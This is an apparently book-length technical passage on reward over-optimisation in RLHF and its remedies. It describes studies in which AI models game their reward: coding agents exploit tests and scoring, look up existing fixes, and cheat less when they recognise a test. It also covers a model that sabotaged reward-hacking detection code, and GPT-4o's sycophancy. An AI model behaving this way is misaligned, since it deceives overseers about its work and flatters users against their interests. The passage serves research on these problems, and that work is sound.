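Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of different strengths to some of their runs and found that the penalties helped no more than stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A run with a penalty settled at a shorter distance, but a run without one had the same gold score when it passed that distance. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes at each update, and this seemed to reduce over-optimisation more than the explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why.

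The penalty may have added so little because reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting point anyway. Lambert's textbook describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that, of the many policies that can solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours those closest to the original model.

That tendency isn't always enough. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, removed the reference policy from the objective and instead rewarded the policy for keeping its output varied. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate that suits training with a KL penalty, all three models quickly over-optimised. At a learning rate ten times lower, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the middle one still over-optimised and never beat its starting point. The smallest model did about as well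 without the bonus for variety, so the bonus was not what kept it stable.

Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, so the odd result for the middle model may be chance. Their findings are compatible with Gao's, since taking smaller steps for the same length of time also keeps the policy closer to where it started. But a developer must choose the learning rate and the stopping point without knowing where quality peaks, so a KL penalty that keeps training stable across a wider range of settings is useful even if it doesn't raise peak quality.

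### When the penalty fails to limit the damage

A KL penalty can help only if exploiting the reward model requires a large KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether it does depends on how common very large errors in the reward are. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a large value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

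Suppose the probability that the reward model overrates a response by more than t points is 1/t³. A policy could behave exactly like the reference policy except once in 100,000 responses, when it writes something that the reward model overrates by more than a million points. Its average score would rise by at least 10, while its KL divergence from the reference policy would be only about 0.0003 nats. Almost all of its responses would be no better than before. If the errors were light-tailed instead, with a probability of e⁻ᵗ, the same change in behaviour would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

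If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, yet be no more useful than it. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They note that other policies also score well, so whether training finds such a policy depends on how it proceeds. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty keeps improving the optimal policy's responses, without limit if response quality has no upper bound.

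*Catastrophic Goodhart* looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. The paper also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If a policy used the best one found in 1% of its responses, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02 points, while its KL divergence from the reference model would be about 13 nats. This suggests that catastrophic Goodhart is not a practical problem for these two models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts and newer reward models may differ.

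If the errors had been independent of quality, light tails should have protected Gao's policies too. Kwa and colleagues therefore think that in practice the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only middling responses have any error. The highest scores then go almost entirely to overrated middling responses, and selecting harder for high scores never finds an excellent one. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

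### Correlated proxies and a steeper penalty

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the observation that developers choose a proxy because it seems to track the true objective in the behaviour they have seen. They call a proxy correlated if its scores have a positive correlation, ρ, with true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

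This definition is more practical than Skalse's because it ignores harmless ranking mistakes and compares the result with a model the developer already has. Under Skalse's definition, almost any proxy is hackable. In the three-response example, the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.79 under the reference policy, even though the proxy scores the worst response highest. Under the policy trained with λ = 0.25, the correlation is −0.98.

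Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much true reward a policy gains over the reference policy:

(gain in true reward) / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [(gain in proxy score) / σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

The two σ terms are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy score under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of how far the policy has moved:

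χ²(π, π_ref) = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − 1

with the average taken over the trained policy's responses. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself. A response that the trained policy writes 1,000 times as often as the reference policy therefore contributes 6.9 to the KL average but 1,000 to the χ² average. A policy can't shift much probability onto very unusual responses without a large χ² penalty.

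For the three-response example, the policy that maximises E[r] − λχ² is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · [1 + (r(y) − r̄) / (2λ)]

as long as no probability comes out negative. Here r̄ is the reference policy's average proxy score, 0.6525. The score now has a linear effect on the probability and not an exponential one. With λ = 0.1, the good, mediocre and exploit responses have probabilities of 0.82, 0.17 and 0.01, and the expected true value is 0.88. No KL penalty does better than 0.68. The lower limit guarantees a gain of at least 0.14 for this policy, and the actual gain is 0.23. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the square root of χ², but the plain version is easier to solve by hand. The example also suits χ² because the exploit is so rare under the reference policy.

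In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, the χ² penalty had a much smaller advantage over the KL penalty. A large reward model stood in for the true reward, and the starting policy scored 16.37. Training with no penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94, but the KL result varied by 0.27 across five repeated runs, about twice the difference between the two. The experiment is good evidence for using some penalty, but only weak evidence for preferring χ². Laidlaw and colleagues also chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do.

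The choice of penalty may matter more for agents that act over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the reference policy but led to dangerous glucose levels over time. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often two policies reach each situation, not only what they do there. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

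### Using several reward models

Another approach is to make the score harder to exploit by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and combining their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a weighted variance term that penalises disagreement between the models.

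Suppose five reward models score the exploit from the example, and one wrongly gives it 3 points while the others give it 0. The mean is 0.6, which still beats the mediocre response's 0.5. Using the lowest score instead gives 0, and subtracting a disagreement penalty from the mean gives −0.12, since the penalty is 0.72 at a weight of 0.5. But if all five models give the exploit 3 points, all three methods give 3.

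Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five proxies, mostly with 44 million parameters each. The five proxies learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's initial values and the order of its training data. In some experiments, they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. With best-of-n and these labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Taking the lowest of the five scores or penalising disagreement between the proxies prevented over-optimisation for n up to 12,500, but taking the mean did not.

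With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A better score thus allows a weaker limit on the policy, since a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which also held back much of the improvement.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models were less effective when trained on human comparisons. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each version into five reward models per task. The 25 models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of the same 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

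Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked best. In best-of-n summarisation tests at the largest model size, the summaries they chose beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. With reinforcement learning, they also had the fewest cases in which quality fell as the training objective improved. Pretraining several language models is expensive, so most developers would probably use ensembles that share a pretraining run.

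Some exploits earned high rewards from every model in the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers that contained lists rose to roughly 50%. Only about 8% of the answers in the comparison data contained lists, and the share was about the same for preferred and rejected answers, so nobody inspecting the data would have predicted the increase. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models score borderline cases differently but extrapolate in the same way to responses far from their training data.

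Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. As an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one that training on the average of all such models would produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models, so halving it takes four times as many models. If the average is biased, adding models doesn't remove the bias.

Coste's experiment was set up in a way that favours its result, because a gold model both supplied the labels and judged the outcome. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human choices and then inspected the output for exploits, which is closer to what a developer faces. Their more cautious conclusion is probably the better guide.

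### A cap on each reward

If a reward is informative only up to a certain level, training can aim for that level instead of the maximum. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls this level the proxy point, beyond which further increases in the score make quality worse.

In one experiment, researchers trained the small language model GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation, using two rewards. One measured how closely the line's wording matched a human's, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The average of several other text measures served as the true objective. When the researchers optimised either reward alone, the true objective rose and then fell. The best combination of the two scores differed from the scores at which the true objective had peaked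 for each reward alone, because the rewards were correlated and raising one affected the other.

In one version of the method, the policy stays as close as possible to the reference policy while bringing each reward to a target called its proxy point, and no further. A Lagrange multiplier sets each reward's weight, and training adjusts it automatically. The weight rises when the reward is below its target and falls when the reward is above it. The weight can become negative, which penalises further increases in that reward. Looser versions stop counting a reward once it reaches its target, but it may drift past the target as training raises the other reward.

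Moskovitz and colleagues report that the caps prevented over-optimisation and improved the true objective. Finding the proxy points is the hard part. The team either fitted a surface to the results of several complete training runs or searched for the points during a single run. Both methods required measuring the true objective repeatedly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the idea to a learned reward model. To find the cap, the researchers ran unpenalised training several times, compared the scores with a gold model's, and kept the most conservative proxy point. A developer would need human judgements in place of the gold model.

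### A separate model for harm

A single reward model has to trade helpfulness against harm, and raters may weigh the two inconsistently. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A detailed answer to someone who asks how to become a serial killer can then rank above another response for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

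The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings trained a cost model, C, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Crowdworkers also marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and the cost model learned to score safe responses below zero and unsafe ones above it. Unlike an ordinary reward-model score, the cost therefore has a meaningful zero point. Training then solves

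maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where d is a safety margin. A Lagrange multiplier μ turns this into a single objective, E[R] − μ(E[C] + d). While the policy is too harmful on average, μ rises and harm becomes more expensive. Once the policy satisfies the constraint, μ falls, and additional caution earns little or nothing. This addresses the problem that Bai and colleagues had with policies that kept recommending professional help.

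Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, collecting new comparisons in each round. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original. The method also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than fixed weights did.

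The constraint applies to average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce rare but severe harm. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, and the policy passes as long as the required margin below zero is no more than 0.49. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be safe but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average instead.

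Later work has tightened the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two examples by Chittepu and colleagues. Their 2025 method, HC-RLHF, replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability, so a lucky sample of responses is less likely to make an unsafe policy look safe. Their 2026 method, RAD, compares whole distributions of costs instead of averages, which should make it harder for many very safe responses to offset a few terrible ones. But a guarantee about measured costs can't correct a cost model that scores a harmful response as safe. Laidlaw and colleagues object more generally that constrained training replaces the difficulty of designing a reward with the difficulty of choosing the right constraints and weights.

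### Collecting fresh comparisons

Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. They train the policy for a while, ask people to compare its new responses, train a new reward model on those comparisons, and continue. This gives the reward model evidence about the kind of response the policy now writes, without restricting the policy itself.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, in k rounds of equal length. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total gain in gold score is

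R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Splitting a distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the gain from a single round. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain from a single round peaks at 1.36, when d = 2.72. Splitting that distance into four rounds would add 1.88, for a total of 3.24.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. It can't hold indefinitely, because ten rounds could then achieve ten times the peak gain of one. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, but they did not test how many. Diminishing returns seem likely, since Bai's reward models became less accurate as the policies improved. According to Gao and colleagues, new rounds also don't change the effect of ordinary noise in the reward model, because that effect is part of α.

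New comparisons, like user feedback, correct only the errors that people notice. If a policy writes confident answers with mistakes that raters can't detect, further rounds of training may reinforce this behaviour.

### How to know when to stop

Each of these limits has a setting that the reward-model score can't determine. Researchers who tested the limits usually had access to some version of the true objective.

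| Limit | What a developer must choose | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| KL or χ² penalty | The weight λ | Laidlaw and colleagues kept the weight with the highest true reward |
| Ensemble | The penalty for disagreement | Coste and colleagues kept the weight that performed best |
| Cap on each reward | The proxy point | Moskovitz and colleagues measured the true objective repeatedly |
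| Separate cost model | The zero point and the safety margin | Dai and colleagues used crowdworkers' safety labels and a margin set by hand |

A developer without a gold model needs other evidence of when to stop training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes early-stopping indicators among the available defences. Developers monitor these signals during training so that they can halt a run before quality collapses. Disagreement between reward models is a plausible indicator, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that it grew as training went on, especially between models from different pretraining runs. It is easy to measure, but it would not have revealed the lists or the longer summaries, because the reward models scored those similarly.

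The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. Human judgements are the most direct evidence of quality, but measuring a win rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,400 comparisons. Repeating this at ten checkpoints in a training run would take 24,000, and a decline of one percentage point between two checkpoints could still go unnoticed.

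## Whether automatically checked rewards close the gap

Penalties and caps limit the damage that a flawed reward model can do. Developers can also try to replace the reward model with a program that checks whether a response is right, and use the result as the reward. This is called a verifiable reward. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the program gives 1 if the model's final answer matches it and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs a test suite, a set of checks that each feed the code an input and compare the output with the expected one. Padding and flattery don't raise the reward in either case, though the proxy problem may remain.

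### Why a check withstands more optimisation

A reward model has to extrapolate to responses unlike those in its training data and gets less reliable as the policy changes, whereas an automatic check applies the same rule to every response. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, reward models picked the best of n answers to school mathematics problems, and as n grew, the results improved and then got worse. More attempts can't make the results worse if a program picks by comparing each answer with the known correct one. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 99.5% chance in 50, and the program will always select a correct answer if there is one.

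A pass also earns the same reward however the policy achieved it, so an exploit can't outscore a correct solution. The idealised formula for training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, exp(1/λ), so the ratio of exploits to correct solutions stays the same as under the reference policy. The table shows two invented tasks with λ = 0.1.

| | Solves the task | Passes through an exploit | Fails |
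|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task, before training | 30% | 0.1% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary task, after training | 99.7% | 0.3% | about 0.01% |
| Hard task, before training | 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.89% |
| Hard task, after training | 9% | 87% | 4% |

The ordinary task starts with the same probabilities as the earlier three-response example, where a flawed reward model led to the exploit 88% of the time even at a λ of 0.25. An automatic check keeps the exploit rare on this task, but on the hard task the exploit becomes the most likely response, because the reference policy was ten times as likely to produce it as a solution. Real training runs don't follow the formula exactly, and behaviour that a policy learns on hard tasks may carry over to easy ones.

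### What a test suite leaves out

Suppose an online shop charges customers twice when they click "Pay" twice, and the owner asks a coding agent to fix the bug. A coding agent is a model that can read and edit files and run commands.

| The tests check that | The owner also needs |
|---|---|
| One click leads to one charge | A customer who orders the same thing again an hour later to pay again |
| Two clicks within a second lead to one charge | The fix to work when two different servers receive the clicks |
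| The shop's older tests still pass | A customer whose first payment failed to be able to try again |
| | Code that the next programmer can follow |
| | A warning that nobody has tried the fix with the real payment provider |
| | A question about refunds for customers who have already paid twice |

An agent could reject any payment that matches an earlier one in customer and amount. This would pass all the tests, but the shop would turn away repeat orders. A hurried programmer might make the same mistake in good faith. An agent could also pass all the tests by writing code that recognises the customers in them and behaves correctly only for those customers, which no one would do in good faith. The owner could add tests for the first three needs in the right-hand column, but it is hard to see what test would cover the other three.

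Developers can make tests much harder to cheat. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long programming projects, treats the agent's code as potentially hostile. The code can't read the expected outputs or write to the file that holds the reward, and a step scores zero if fewer tests run than expected. Some of the benchmark's tests are public, so it also uses altered versions with different expected outputs, which an agent can't have memorised. These measures guard against the dishonest solution to the payment bug, but not against the honest mistake unless someone thinks to test for repeat orders.

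Tests can also reject correct work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes tests that check something unrelated to the task, or that expect the original programmer's spelling mistake in the output. When the team used a language model to filter out tasks with such tests before training, results improved on two benchmarks and stayed about the same on a third.

Mathematics has a smaller version of the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that a reward for the final answer does not depend on how the model reached it, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning scores as well as a valid derivation. This matters a lot to a student trying to learn the method, even if someone who only wants the number would hardly care.

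### How often models exploit the checks

METR measured this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems with numerical scores, OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%). On HCAST, a larger set made up mostly of software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). METR thinks the rates probably differ because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench but not on HCAST. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program faster but interfered with the timing measurement instead. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour was what the user had wanted, it answered no every time, so a misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to explain the behaviour.

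Another weakness of coding benchmarks built from old bugs is that a correct fix already exists somewhere. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used an AI agent to review runs on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up 63% of its successful fixes instead of working them out. Scores dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access.

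*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested recent coding models on 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, three times each, with no network access and every trace of the later fix removed. Nearly every model still searched for the fix, usually after a legitimate attempt had stalled, and these searches were concentrated on the hardest tasks. This fits the calculation for the hard task above. But the finding that nearly every model did this may overstate the problem, because Gui puts some searches of installed software in the most serious category, and an engineer might run those for ordinary reasons.

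Gui believes that models learn this habit from training tasks that leak the answer. *The Verification Horizon* has more direct evidence, because the Qwen team trained a model with and without a monitor that looked for shortcuts. The team had already removed later changes from the project histories and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. The monitor examined everything the agent did, such as the commands it ran and the files it opened, and lowered the reward for suspicious steps. The figures below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and each total is the sum of the other two rows.

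| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

In the run without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while the rate of clean solutions fell sharply late in training, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have picked the wrong model. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with reward models, but here a program did the scoring.

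The same monitor shaped the training and measured the result, a weakness that Ulurmak and Kurban warn about. Any shortcut the monitor missed counted as a clean solution. The team kept adding new patterns to the monitor during training, which reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it. Even so, missed shortcuts alone can't easily explain a fall of 28 percentage points in flagged successes together with a rise of 20 points in clean ones.

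### From cheating on tests to other bad behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways, so developers can't treat cheating as only a coding problem. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments that they knew were vulnerable. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on all their measures of misalignment, although nobody had trained it to. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

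Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts only partly repaired the damage. The model behaved well in conversations that resembled those prompts but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Telling the model in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers think that a model that cheats against instructions learns to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general, and that permission to cheat breaks this association.

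The permission only limits what else the model learns. It doesn't improve the proxy, because the tests still reward the wrong thing and the model still exploits them. The documents and the choice of environments also made cheating unusually likely in this experiment, so 12% is not an estimate for an ordinary product. But the experiment does show that an error in a coding test can affect behaviour unrelated to the test.

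### Rates for models released in 2026

Developers now often report rates of reward hacking in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly. The newest outside figures are in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong forum post about one coding environment with a planted shortcut.

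| Model | Kind of task | Rate of cheating | Rate with an added instruction or notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible | 45.0% | 37.5% (told not to cheat) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible | 37.5% | 20.0% (told not to cheat) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Planted shortcut | 57% | 53% (told that the test measures behaviour) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Planted shortcut | 34% | 7% (told that the test measures behaviour) |

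These rates don't carry over to everyday use, because an impossible task has no honest way to pass and a planted shortcut is easier to find than most natural ones. On an unfinished benchmark of several environments, peralice found that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of them. Its cheating rate averaged about 10% across the benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. The newest models therefore seem to cheat less, at least when the shortcut is obvious.

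The last row of the table makes even that conclusion uncertain. If a model cheats much less when it recognises a test, the test will understate how often it cheats in real work. peralice calls the results, which come from only a couple of days of research, very tentative. In the few cases that the graders flagged, Fable 5.2 had reported using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. These cases had looked like mistakes by the graders until a closer reading.

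Cases like this show how hard it is to count exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes in 89 coding environments so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without anyone interpreting what the agent did. This makes the count more reliable for the planted loopholes, but it doesn't cover loopholes that nobody knew about.

### Behaviour that no program can check

An automatic check needs a criterion that someone can state in advance and a program can apply, and much of what people want from an assistant has none. The right tone depends on the reader. Whether the agent should ask the shop's owner about refunds before finishing depends on what the owner already knows and how disruptive the question would be. Counting the questions in a response doesn't show which were worth asking.

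Honesty is a partial exception, because a program can check factual claims when it has the answers. But the usual scoring, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, encourages bluffing. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With c = 3, a model that is less than 75% sure scores better on average by saying "I don't know". The developer can reward admitting uncertainty on questions with known answers, but has to hope that the habit carries over to other questions.

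User complaints suggest how much a good test suite could cover. The Qwen team analysed about 125,000 sessions between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. Of the reasons for negative feedback, 56.6% were errors in carrying out the task, many of which better tests could presumably catch. Another 21.1% were misunderstandings of what the engineer wanted. Even in programming, where checks are easiest to write, tests help less with these misunderstandings, because whoever writes the tests may misunderstand the request in the same way.

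### Rubrics bring the reward model back

When no automatic check exists, developers increasingly have a language model judge whether a response meets each criterion in a written list, called a rubric. *The Verification Horizon* describes rubrics for websites that average about 26 items per task. More than a third of the items concern whether the site works, and the rest cover things like content, layout and appearance. Rubrics have two advantages over an ordinary reward model. Developers can read, debate and correct the criteria, and a narrow question, such as whether a menu opens, is easier to judge than overall quality.

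But a learned model still decides whether the response meets each criterion, and training then maximises the scores it gives. The Qwen team compared rubric judges with people on 671 website tasks. The judges ranked eight models in much the same order as people did (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91). They agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons, though ties may have lowered that figure. Many mistakes average out in a ranking, but reinforcement learning acts on the score of each response.

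When the team trained a policy against judges that were given the source code and screenshots, the policy again learned to exploit length, raising its score by writing longer and longer code. Training against a judge that was given recordings of a program clicking the page's buttons and filling in its forms led to better test scores and kept the length stable. This suggests that learned judges are harder to exploit when they have evidence of what the product does, which for a website means running it. There is no obvious equivalent for a condolence letter or career advice.

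Learned judges can be unreliable even on questions that a program could settle. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined a language model that judged whether a new test would block a known exploit. Running the tests could check 61 of the judge's "yes" verdicts, and 30 of those verdicts were wrong. A developer who relied on this judge would have thought that many faulty tests were fixed when they weren't.

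### How far the objection succeeds

The objection holds where the check and the aim are nearly the same. If someone wants the solution to an equation, or a proof that a computer can verify line by line, they have little reason to worry that more training will make the answers worse. The remaining risk is mostly in the set-up. For example, the model may be able to find the answer key, or the formal statement may not match the intended problem.

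Automatically checked rewards partly close the gap in programming. Tests remove the preference for answers that merely look good, and an exploit has no advantage over a real solution that the policy can find. The developer still has to worry about needs that the tests don't cover and ways to get the answer without doing the work. *The Verification Horizon* cites Skalse and colleagues when it calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective", but their theorem doesn't show that training will find an exploit. The Qwen team's monitor nearly eliminated the shortcuts it could recognise. Since the monitor and the sealed project histories are themselves guardrails, the experiment supports the case for limits from outside the score. Unlike a KL penalty, these limits restrict how the policy earns its reward and leave it free to move as far from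 the reference policy as the task requires.

The objection hardly applies to most of what an assistant does in conversation, because no automatic check exists to replace the reward model. A general product also uses one model for everything. Better rewards for mathematics and code would not correct that model's tone or judgement, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that bad rewards in those areas could make its behaviour worse elsewhere.

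## Checks, rules and filters around the released model

Developers have to train assistants on imperfect scores for most of what they do in conversation, so they also put limits on the finished model. Some of these limits failed and others worked when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. OpenAI published two accounts of the update.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update reached all users on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Lambert quotes its answer to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet: "That's incredibly powerful." Another user posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote some that celebrated hunger, according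 to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. The new signal therefore rewarded quality in some conversations and flattery in others, and training pushed the model towards both.

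Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish the weights on its reward signals, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher.

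| | Weight on primary signal | Weight on user feedback | Candid answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 20% | +0.5 |
| With either of two changes | 65% | 35% | +0.125 |
| With both changes | 50% | 50% | −0.25 |

The candid answer still gets the higher reward after either change alone, so testing the changes separately would reveal no problem, but the two together give the flattering answer the higher reward. Under the idealised formula for training with a KL penalty, at λ = 0.1, a policy that initially wrote the two answers equally often would write the candid one 99% of the time before the update and the flattering one 92% of the time after it.

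OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of the two accounts, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. This is compatible with the longer account, since a thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer when they read it.

OpenAI had tested the update before launch. The model generally did well on fixed sets of test prompts, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the launch tests measured it. The company weighed the good test results against a few testers' unease and decided to launch.

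The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI says that such tests draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had just rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up, so a favourable rating partly showed that the model had learned to earn one. Ulurmak and Kurban's warning about reusing the reward to measure quality therefore also applies to ratings from live users. The testers' unease came from outside the score, and developers need this kind of evidence if the argument for guardrails is right.

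The episode is weaker evidence about whether quality falls once optimisation passes a certain point. OpenAI changed what it rewarded and did not publish a comparison of the same rewards at several strengths of training. The new rewards may have been a worse proxy from the start, in which case stopping training earlier would only have made the same fault milder.

OpenAI monitored use of the model for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

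### A habit learned from a personality reward

A second case had a much sillier symptom and a better-documented cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI found the connection after GPT-5.4 made the habit worse. Nerdy, one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The Nerdy system prompt called for playful language, which explains some of the difference. The rest came from the reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward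 tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problem without them.

OpenAI had applied the reward only to Nerdy responses, but the habit spread to other responses. During training, mentions rose by almost the same proportion with or without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also reuses some of its models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

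OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. When employees noticed that GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction against this to the standing prompt.

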